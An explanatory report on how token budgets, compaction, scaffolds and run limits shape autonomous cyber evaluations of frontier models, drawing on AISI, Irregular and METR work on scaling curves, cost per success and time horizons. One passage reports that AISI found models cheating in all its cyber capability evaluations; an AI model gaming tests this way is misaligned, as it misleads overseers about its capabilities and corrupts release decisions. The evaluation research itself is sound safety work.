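# Run length and token budgets in autonomous cyber evaluations of frontier AI models

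## What "length" means in an autonomous cyber test

An autonomous cyber evaluation measures whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack without a person directing it. The evaluator sets up an isolated target, gives the model a goal and some tools, and lets it work until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit. AI developers run these tests on their own models, often before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, and private security firms such as Irregular run them too. The results inform decisions about which models to release and with what safeguards.

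For some years, the limit on a run had little effect on the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that many models stopped making progress early because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly added cost. Since November 2025, the newest models have kept making progress with budgets many times larger than the usual ones, so the result now depends partly on when the evaluator stops the run.

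### How a test runs

AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents the general-purpose scaffold in Inspect, the testing framework AISI publishes. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A prompt states the goal, which in the simplest example is to find a string in a given format using a Linux machine. The scaffold gives the model a command line and a text editor. The model reasons briefly and issues a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and issues the next command. Each such cycle is a turn. If the model writes text without using a tool, which is usually an oversight, the scaffold sends a stock message urging it to continue.

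When the model submits an answer, a scoring program checks it. By default, the model gets one submission per run, but an evaluator can allow several, in which case the model continues working after a wrong answer.

A run can also end by reaching a limit. A model can get stuck with no realistic prospect of finishing, and a single command can hang indefinitely, so AISI's *Setting Limits* recommends caps on some combination of time, messages, turns, cost and tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes). When a run reaches a cap, the framework scores whatever the model has at that moment, nearly always as incorrect, rather than reporting an error. A run stopped one command short of the goal therefore usually gets a zero, just like a run that was hopeless from the first hour.

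Scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to read the record of a successful run and check that the model solved the intended problem before they rely on the result.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

Most of the tests are capture-the-flag tasks, hacking puzzles in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. AISI has a suite of 96. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes them as ranging from a "technical non-expert" level to an "expert" level, which typically calls for ten or more years of experience. The tasks cover skills such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Solving one puzzle gives the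 model nothing it can use in the next.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines on four subnetworks and an attack path of 32 steps. Each step gives the attacker the access needed for the next. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that such ranges are built because real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. A model in a range has to track which machines it controls and which passwords it has found. It also has to choose between routes, recognise dead ends, and sometimes return to a detail it saw hundreds of turns earlier.

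A model's chance of completing a long chain of steps depends heavily on whether it can recover from failures. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each step, independently of the others, its chance of completing 32 steps in a row is 0.95^32, or about 19%. If it can notice a failure and try each step a second time, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of completing the chain rises to about 92%. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and real failures are not independent. But a second try uses turns and tokens that a tight budget does not allow.

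A chain also leaves untested any skills needed only after the point where the model stops. The first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI drew no firm conclusion about its skill with industrial systems. The reason a model stalls at a particular step can also be unclear. It may lack the hacking skill that step needs, or it may be unable to sustain a plan for so long, and AISI notes that the two can't be told apart from a record of steps completed.

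Irregular similarly separates "Atomic Challenges" from longer scenarios. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its older GPT-5.6 Sol differed less on the atomic challenges because both already did well on many of them.

### Six measures of length

Reports of these tests call an attack long in at least six senses.

Human task time is the time a skilled person needs for the same task, so it doesn't depend on which model attempts it. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its puzzles. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates, which may be too high or too low, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. A model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, is also measured in human task time. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. This is the time a human expert would need, and it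 doesn't measure how long the model took.

Run time is the clock time that passes during the model's own attempt. It depends partly on factors unrelated to the model's ability, such as a queue for a busy server, so Inspect can separately count "working time", which leaves out most of the waiting. A longer run time does not in itself show greater ability. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the better attacker of the two, reached the same goal on Zero Energy, a hardened range that AISI built in 2026. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a median run of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

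Tokens measure how much text the model has processed. The usual count includes both what the model reads and what it writes, and the model rereads the run's history at each turn. Inspect can instead count only output, or give input a lower weight, so a "50-million-token limit" is ambiguous until the evaluator states which tokens count.

Each turn is one call to the model. A turn may list the files in a folder or start a computation that runs overnight.

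Steps completed can be counted only when the evaluator has divided the task into stages, as in a cyber range. It is the only one of the six measures that tracks progress toward the goal, though 16 of 32 steps may not be half of the work.

A run's cost depends on how many tokens it uses and the price per token, which varies widely between models. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

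An invented run shows how much the six can differ. A model attacks a range of ten steps, with a limit of 50 million tokens. It completes five steps in its first 60 turns. The sixth step needs a heavy computation, which the model starts with a single command and which takes three hours. The model spends its remaining turns, about 400, on the seventh step without completing it, and the run ends at the token limit.

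| Measure | Reading when the run ends | What could change it with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Human task time | 12 hours for all ten steps; 4 hours for the six completed | A faster or slower expert; an estimate in place of a timed attempt |
| Run time | 9 hours | Faster servers |
| Tokens | 50 million, of which about 1 million are output | A rule that counts output only |
| Turns | 465 | More commands in each turn |
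| Steps completed | 6 of 10 | A finer or coarser division of the attack |
| Cost | $25 | A new price list |

"A nine-hour attack", "an attempt at a 12-hour task" and "a $25 hack" are all accurate descriptions of this run. One turn took a third of the run time but used almost no tokens. The model completed no steps in the last 400 turns, which accounted for most of the tokens and cost.

That last pattern also appears in real data. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents by cost, tokens and tool calls. Success on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose with both cost and tokens. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score at lower cost and with fewer tokens than some other models, while agents built on DeepSeek's models made more tool calls and levelled off at lower scores. Spending is a measure of length that evaluators can control,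 but it is a poor measure of progress.

### How a run outlasts the model's context window

A model can read only a fixed number of tokens at a time, called its context window. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains that in a long run, the instructions, tool descriptions and every command with its result take up room in this window. When a request no longer fits, the provider rejects it and the session stalls. Inspect's standard scaffold ends the run at that point unless the evaluator has chosen otherwise.

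On those terms, the invented run would stop early. Suppose its window holds 200,000 tokens, the opening instructions take 20,000, and each turn adds 8,000 tokens of commands and results. At turn *k* the model then reads 20,000 + 8,000 × (*k* − 1) tokens. The 24th turn would need 204,000 tokens, more than the window holds, so the run would end after 23 turns. By then the model would have processed about 2.5 million tokens, most of them text it had already read, and used a twentieth of its budget.

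Compaction avoids this limit by replacing earlier parts of the run with a summary. In Inspect it starts by default when the input reaches 90% of the context window. AISI's *Compaction* lists what the standard summary should contain: the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and any context worth preserving. The scaffold can also warn the model beforehand so that it saves file paths or decisions to a file for later use. Methods that use less compute skip the summary and delete old command results or the oldest messages. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer compaction in their own services, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives a second reason to use it, which is that response quality declines as a conversation grows.

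If each summary brings the invented run back to 20,000 tokens, the window fills again after 20 turns. Turns then use just under 100,000 tokens each on average throughout the run, so 465 turns and 23 summaries use about 50 million tokens. Without compaction, a bigger budget would not have made the run longer, because the run would have filled the window and ended long before it reached the budget limit.

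Summarizing the history loses detail. If the summary omits a password from turn 40, the model can no longer see it, although the evaluator's log still contains the full history. Performance on a long run therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model, and AISI acknowledges that it cannot precisely separate the two contributions in its own results. Work on the scaffold is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance.

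### Lower bounds, upper bounds and budget-limited failures

If a model has genuinely taken over a network once, it can do so under those conditions, even if later attempts fail. A success therefore sets a lower bound on the model's capability. Even a perfect score is only a lower bound, because a test cannot measure ability beyond its hardest task. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and AISI still presented the results as the models' minimum capabilities, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

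Failures are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on how the run ended. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, each with a limit of 50 million tokens. Three succeed, two end when the model submits a wrong answer, and five are still running when they reach the limit. The evaluator knows only that these five budget-limited failures would have needed more than 50 million tokens to succeed, if they could have succeeded at all. Statisticians call such data censored, as when a medical trial closes while some patients are still alive. With unlimited tokens, between three and eight of the ten attempts would have succeeded, so the published score would be 30%, but the data are consistent with a success rate as high as 80%. If all seven failures had reached the limit, the data would be consistent with a rate as high as 100%.

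The model could score above 80%. Ten attempts are a small sample, and the two runs that ended in a wrong answer might have succeeded with a better scaffold.

Evaluators can plot success against token budget without new runs, because the logs record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. From these they can calculate how many attempts would have succeeded under a smaller limit. *Beyond Success Rate* treats this retrospective comparison, with the same model and the same completed run, as the most credible kind. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that if the resulting scaling curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is a lower bound. A plateau, where extra budget adds almost nothing, is better evidence of a limit, though only for that scaffold and up to that budget. The longest tasks tend to need the most tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first,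 and these tasks matter most for assessing the risk of sustained attacks. AISI therefore asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a short test.

The distinction matters most before release. Developers' safety frameworks name capabilities that require stricter safeguards, and one success on a suitable test may be enough to show that a model has such a capability. To conclude that the model lacks it, the developer needs an upper bound on what the model can do. AISI published a template for these "inability" arguments in November 2024. They rely on failed runs, so they are only as strong as the evidence that a larger budget would not have led to success. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra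 had reached its highest cyber threshold.

Attackers are not bound by the evaluator's limit, and as the price per token falls, they can afford to go further past it. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. A developer that set its threshold at 20% and tested only at 2 million tokens would release the model, believing it was safely below the threshold.

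## Short hacking tasks run with much larger budgets

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular published an experiment on how much the usual limits had lowered models' measured performance. Each ran part of its private collection of cyber tasks on frontier models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI used compaction, and Irregular used a similar method.

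Older and newer models both solved more tasks with a larger budget, but the newer ones gained more from increases at the high end of the budget range. AISI concluded that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allow. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget raised AISI's success rates by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Each additional point therefore takes more tokens than the last. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million raises the success rate about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens.

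AISI ran enough attempts to show this trend but too few to estimate success rates precisely, and it warns that the plateaus could shift with larger samples.

Single runs were cheap, but the cost adds up over many runs. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few.

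Other researchers still use much tighter limits. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines how six models reach their answers on 240 hacking challenges. It caps each attempt at $3 and counts any attempt that exceeds the cap as a failure. This matters little for studying how successful runs work, but it makes the success rates lower bounds.

### Cost per success

An attacker who can try again also pays for the failed attempts, so Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. If a model succeeds in one run out of 20 and each run costs $10, a success costs $200. Almost any attacker could afford that, even though the success rate is only 5%.

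The result depends on when the evaluator stops the runs. Suppose a model attempts one task ten times, at $0.20 per million tokens. Four attempts succeed, after 3, 8, 12 and 40 million tokens, and the other six would never succeed.

| Limit per attempt | Tokens used by all ten attempts | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20 million | $4.00 | 0 | No success to divide by |
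| 5 million | 48 million | $9.60 | 1 | $9.60 |
| 12 million | 107 million | $21.40 | 3 | $7.13 |
| 50 million | 363 million | $72.60 | 4 | $18.15 |

AISI and Irregular both found that, on their difficult tasks, the cost per success falls and then rises as the limit increases. With a very low limit, the money goes to attempts that stop before they could have finished. Raising the limit lets some of them succeed, so the cost per success falls. Eventually most of the extra money goes to runs that can no longer succeed, because the model has made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it cannot solve, and the cost per success rises again.

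AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, to get the most information without overspending. That budget gives a good estimate of what an attack would cost, because an attacker who can restart freely would give up on a run at that point. However, it is a poor test of what the model can do at all. In the example, the cheapest limit, 12 million tokens, misses the success at 40 million. If that had been the only success, the score would have been zero.

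### The slope of the curve at the limit

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measure how fast a scaling curve is still rising when the test ends. Most of the team works at AISI. Their cyber data include 71 capture-the-flag tasks and ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to a checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model made five attempts per task with a limit of 50 million tokens, counting input, output and reasoning.

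For each run *i*, they take the final score *s*ᵢ, which is 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise, and the token count *κ*ᵢ at which the run first reached that score. The curve for one run is then

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The scaling curve *y*(*t*) is the average of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all runs. It can never fall, because a run that has succeeded by 10 million tokens still counts as a success at 50 million.

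The slope at the cap, meaning the largest budget in the test, is

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

The numerator is the gain from the second half of the budget. Doubling a budget is about 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so dividing the gain by log₁₀(2) gives percentage points per tenfold increase. If a model has solved 60% of tasks at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. At that rate, raising the limit from 50 million to 100 million tokens would add 3 points, and raising it from 50 million to 500 million would add 10.

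McFadyen and colleagues describe the remaining growth as weak when *g* is below 1 point. All ten models were above that threshold on the hacking puzzles, but the threshold is low. With 71 tasks and five attempts each, there are 355 runs per model, so one success adds 0.28 points to the score. One success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.94 and two give 1.9, so two late successes are enough for a model to count as "still rising".

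The comparison between models is stronger evidence. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each curve rises once a model has begun to solve tasks, and ranked the models by that slope and by release date. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean identical order). Newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in budget, so a fixed low limit hides more of their ability than of an older model's. The same problem affects time horizons measured at a fixed budget.

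### How newer models improved

A newer model can score higher by solving tasks that earlier models failed, by solving familiar tasks more consistently, or by using fewer tokens and so finishing within the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model "unlocks", meaning that at least two of its runs solve the task, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs on unlocked tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

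They fitted a regression for each quantity, with release dates scaled so that the oldest model is at 0 and the newest at 1. The coefficient is therefore the estimated change from oldest to newest on a task of average difficulty. On the hacking puzzles:

- reach rose by 49 percentage points
- reliability rose by 22 percentage points
- output tokens per solution fell to about a quarter

The gains in reach and reliability were larger on harder puzzles.

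McFadyen and colleagues attribute progress across all their benchmarks mainly to reach and reliability, because efficiency improved unevenly. That summary fits hacking least well, since hacking had the largest efficiency gain of any domain. Newer models unlock harder puzzles, which may take more tokens, so the team repeated the analysis on the 27 puzzles that all ten models had unlocked. Output tokens on those puzzles still fell by about 60% from the oldest model to the newest.

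The 50-million-token limit also counts all input tokens, so a saving in output tokens does not extend the budget by the same factor. In July 2026 AISI reported that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Benchmarks where a larger budget added little

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with limits far above the lowest ones in common use. In SWE-Bench Pro, models fix problems in real software projects, and in TerminalBench they complete tasks at a command line. In HealthBench, they answer clinical questions and are graded against criteria that physicians wrote. FrontierMath covers expert mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge. The last column below shows each average gain on a common scale.

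| Benchmark | Upper end of usual limits | Limit tested | Average gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |

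The raw gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by very different factors. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget grew by little more than a third, and its score rose almost as steeply as FrontierMath's relative to the budget increase. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems. AISI's hacking tasks also showed a steep rise. The extra 8% of tasks solved between 10 and 50 million tokens works out to about 11 points per tenfold increase in budget, although this is based on tasks solved at least once, while the table uses average scores.

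Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench are flat for different reasons. AISI reports a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens on the two software benchmarks together, so SWE-Bench Pro looks flat partly because its usual limit is already high. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that more computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. HealthBench gives the model no tools and nothing to test an answer against. McFadyen and colleagues, who used a single scaffold, are more cautious and note that the model's knowledge, the automatic grader or the scaffold could each explain the flat curve.

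The way runs ended supports the contrast, since running out of tokens was a common cause of failure on TerminalBench but almost absent on SWE-Bench Pro. When the test told models whether their answers were correct, only 0.3% of SWE-Bench Pro runs used up their tokens. Another 31% ended long before the tokens ran out, because the scaffold stopped models that kept submitting essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, 13% of runs hit the token limit, accounting for 39% of all failures.

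The "usual" limits in the table required some reconstruction because most publications omit them. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including developers' reports and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not report a token limit, 47 a time limit, 57 a turn limit, and 28 the number of answers a model could submit. The sources that disclosed none of these limits included AISI's own 2024 reports on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

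### Telling the model whether its answer is correct

A larger budget is of little use if a model treats an unfinished task as finished and stops. McFadyen and colleagues measured this effect by running the five non-cyber benchmarks under two conditions. In one, the model received the message "Your answer has been saved" after every submission, right or wrong. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In both, the model was invited to refine its answer or try something different.

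Letting models resubmit raised their scores on all five benchmarks, even without feedback. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no significant effect on the final success rate for the other three benchmarks, although on TerminalBench models made 90% of their gains within five submissions when they had feedback and needed up to 14 when they didn't.

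Successful runs with feedback took no fewer submissions than those without it, and took slightly more on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback probably helped by keeping the model searching after a wrong answer it would otherwise have settled for.

The effect of feedback on hacking puzzles is unknown, because every cyber run in the data set had it. Feedback is less artificial in hacking than it would be for a medical question, since an attacker can see whether a password opens an account. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where such an outside check already exists. But a flag checker also confirms that the attacker has reached the final goal, which a real target does not do.

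### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 50 million tokens for a task can use them all in one run or divide them among ten. AISI calls these serial and parallel uses of a budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared them by splitting a total budget *B* into *k* independent runs of *B/k* tokens and counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

With the whole budget available, ten runs beat one on all five non-cyber benchmarks. The gains were largest on the two benchmarks without tools, where the success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gain was 6 points on TerminalBench and about 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On these last three, splitting the budget helped only near the top of the budget range. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only once the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, because shorter runs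 ended before making much progress.

Newer models gained less from splitting a run into shorter ones, and some did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer TerminalBench tasks with ten short runs than with one long one.

Counting a task as solved if any run succeeds also assumes that somebody can identify the successful run. This makes the HealthBench result look better than what a user would get, since a user with ten medical answers has no grader to choose the best. In a hacking puzzle, finding the flag shows that a run succeeded.

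The comparison did not include the hacking puzzles, but a related analysis suggests how they would behave. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, examines individual tasks, whereas most studies examine averages. Judging by its subject and authors, this is the technical paper on "decomposing test-time scaling curves" that AISI announced as forthcoming in July. Its main finding is that successful runs on a given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on one task therefore stays near zero up to some budget and then rises quickly. The curve for a whole suite is smooth because its tasks reach that point at different budgets.

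Whether to spend 50 million tokens on one long run or ten runs of 5 million depends on the task, as two hypothetical puzzles show. The first takes 1 to 3 million tokens to solve, but only 30% of runs find the right idea, and the rest stay stuck on a wrong one. One long run therefore has a 30% chance of solving it, while ten short runs have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of solving it at least once. The second puzzle takes at least 15 million tokens. A single long run may solve it, but the short runs never will, so repeating short runs cannot show what a model could do in a long one.

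Long runs also have diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracks four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates the quality of their solutions on the chess Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Repeated independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because the best of ten attempts has a 10/11 chance of beating one more attempt by the same model. The agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but their rate of improvement peaked and then declined, and at large budgets long runs no longer scaled better than fresh attempts.

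In a July note, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, similarly assumes that agents' returns to extra spending fall off faster than people's on most tasks today, though it allows that this could change. An evaluator looking for the most a model can do therefore needs several runs, each long enough for the hardest task.

### Human task time and the tokens a task needs

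How long is long enough depends on the task. AISI's July analysis took each task that some model had solved and compared the human task time with the fewest tokens any run had needed. It covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking puzzles, with 20 models on the former and 11 on the latter. The relationship is a power law,

tokens = *c* × (human task time)ᵇ,

where *c* is a constant and the exponent *b* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1.0, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. With 0.7, it needs about five times as many. Because the analysis uses the cheapest successful run, AISI argues that the trend reflects the work a task requires as well as inefficient use of tokens. The scatter around the trend is wide.

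AISI also gives rounded figures: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for a week's work. These figures don't fit the exponent. Even with an exponent of 1.0, token use would rise 60-fold from a one-minute task to an hour-long one, but in the rounded figures it rises about a thousandfold. From one minute to a 40-hour working week, or 2,400 minutes, it rises about a millionfold, which would require an exponent of about 1.8. The table starts from 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task.

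| Exponent | One minute | One hour | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5,000 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| 1.8 | 5,000 | about 7 million | about 5 billion |

Generous rounding could reconcile the figures. If week-long work takes 1 billion tokens and the exponent is 1.0, an hour takes 25 million and a minute about 417,000, so "thousands" would have to mean hundreds of thousands. AISI's range The Last Ones, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, suggests a lower figure for a week. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, which scales proportionally to 60 million for a 40-hour week. AISI also described the work behind the power law as forthcoming, and the abstract of Jorgensen and colleagues' paper gives no exponent, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

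The fitted exponent also has weaknesses. The cyber data excludes puzzles that need more than 50 million tokens, which makes the line look flatter than it is. Errors in the human times, many of which are estimates, also flatten it. But easy tasks have more successful runs, so the lowest token count among those runs is more likely to be unusually low, which makes the line steeper.

*Think Fast* (2026) offers a loose check from a different setting by comparing models' time horizons in human time with the same horizons in reasoning tokens. A tenfold increase in human time goes with about 15 times as many tokens, an exponent of about 1.18. That is a little above AISI's range and far below 1.8. With this exponent, if a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, a week-long task would take about 47 million.

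AISI's fitted exponent is a safer guide for setting budgets than its rounded figures, which are best read as orders of magnitude for tasks of very different kinds. Neither shows that models now need more tokens for the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing models that use more compute on a given task with models that take on larger tasks. Newer models needed fewer output tokens on the hacking puzzles that every model could solve, but evaluators still had to raise the limit because the newer models could also solve puzzles that take more work.

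### A billion tokens on one program

The largest budgets in this line of research come from software engineering. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take a human engineer weeks to months. For the original paper, Epoch AI set no time limit and allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs, 20 times AISI's limit for a hacking puzzle. AISI cites a recent model that used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

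Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark in June 2026, solving 56% of the tasks. Import AI (2026) reports that one of its successes took 14 hours and cost $251. METR and Epoch AI believe the program involved would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. If a task of that size used the full billion tokens, that would be 1.5 to 12.5 million tokens per hour of human work. This agrees with AISI's "millions" for an hour and with an exponent near 1.0, which suggests that the "thousands" figure for a minute is too low. But a billion tokens is the budget, and the minimum needed to succeed may be far lower.

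Models have probably seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI found that models succeeded on some programs that passed its memorization check and failed on some that did not, but it cannot rule out that memorization helped.

One attempt at one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human help. Epoch AI's public leaderboard now limits each attempt to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Under that time limit, a 19-day run would be stopped just over a third of the way through, even if it had tokens left.

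## Time horizons that depend on the budget and on the longest task

A time horizon summarizes a model's results on tasks of many lengths as a single task length. METR introduced the measure for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which puts OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes for a 50% chance of success. Horizons for successive models give a doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double. AISI publishes both figures for hacking to help governments prepare for new models. Both change with the token budget, and both become unreliable once models solve the longest tasks in the suite.

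### From success rates to a horizon

The evaluator needs to know how long each task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR thinks these times are probably longer than an expert would need, because its contractors know less about the background of each task than someone who does such work every day. Leaving out failed attempts may make the estimates shorter, since the people who failed would presumably have needed longer.

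METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. By the same rule, checking thousands of files for the same kind of flaw would not be a long hacking task, however many hours it took one person.

The model attempts each task several times, six in METR's current procedure. METR then fits a logistic regression that predicts success from the logarithm of human task time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out. If *T* is the human task time and *P* the model's chance of success, the fitted curve is

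*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* log₂ *T*))).

The number *a* sets the level of the curve, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each time the human task time *T* doubles, *a* − *b* log₂ *T* falls by *b*.

The 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, is the length at which *a* − *b* log₂ *T* equals zero, so

*a* = *b* log₂ *T*₅₀.

For an 80% chance of success, the exponential term must equal 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25. That requires

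*a* − *b* log₂ *T*₈₀ = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

Substituting for *a* gives *b* (log₂ *T*₅₀ − log₂ *T*₈₀) = ln 4, and therefore

*T*₈₀ = *T*₅₀ × 2^(−ln 4 / *b*).

With *b* = 1, the 80% horizon is about 0.38 times the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has an 80% horizon of about 92 minutes. Its chance of success is 73% on a 2-hour task, 27% on an 8-hour task and 12% on a 16-hour task.

The ratio depends heavily on the slope *b*. The table keeps the 50% horizon at 4 hours and changes only *b*. Its last column repeats the calculation for 99%, with ln 99 in place of ln 4.

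| Slope *b* | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 hours | 35 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 1 | 4 hours | 92 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 4 hours | 148 minutes | 49 minutes |

METR does not publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks or small changes in method could alter the results substantially.

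A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to how a model will do on any one task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If every human time in a suite is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon will be too, but the doubling time won't change because the error multiplies old and new horizons by the same factor. Two suites can therefore give different horizons for the same model and still show the same rate of improvement across models. An error that affects only the long tasks would distort both the horizons and the doubling time.

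### AISI's cyber horizons with 2.5 million tokens

AISI's published time horizons focus on the 80% success level and come from its capture-the-flag tasks. It allows each attempt 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. In May 2026, AISI acknowledged that this setup understates what models can do. It kept the token cap to keep results comparable across years, and because newer models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon.

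In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 50% and 80% horizons were both doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The length of task a model can complete grows nearly threefold in a year under the earlier estimate and nearly sixfold under the later one.

The 4.7-month estimate is based on few models, so AISI recalculated it leaving out each model in turn and got results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also applied the same 80% threshold to METR's software results and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. This similarity makes it less likely that the pace is specific to AISI's puzzles, although the two organisations tested many of the same models.

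Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both of AISI's trends. AISI said it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its task suite could no longer measure their time horizons accurately. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours, only six would take 8 hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on those six.

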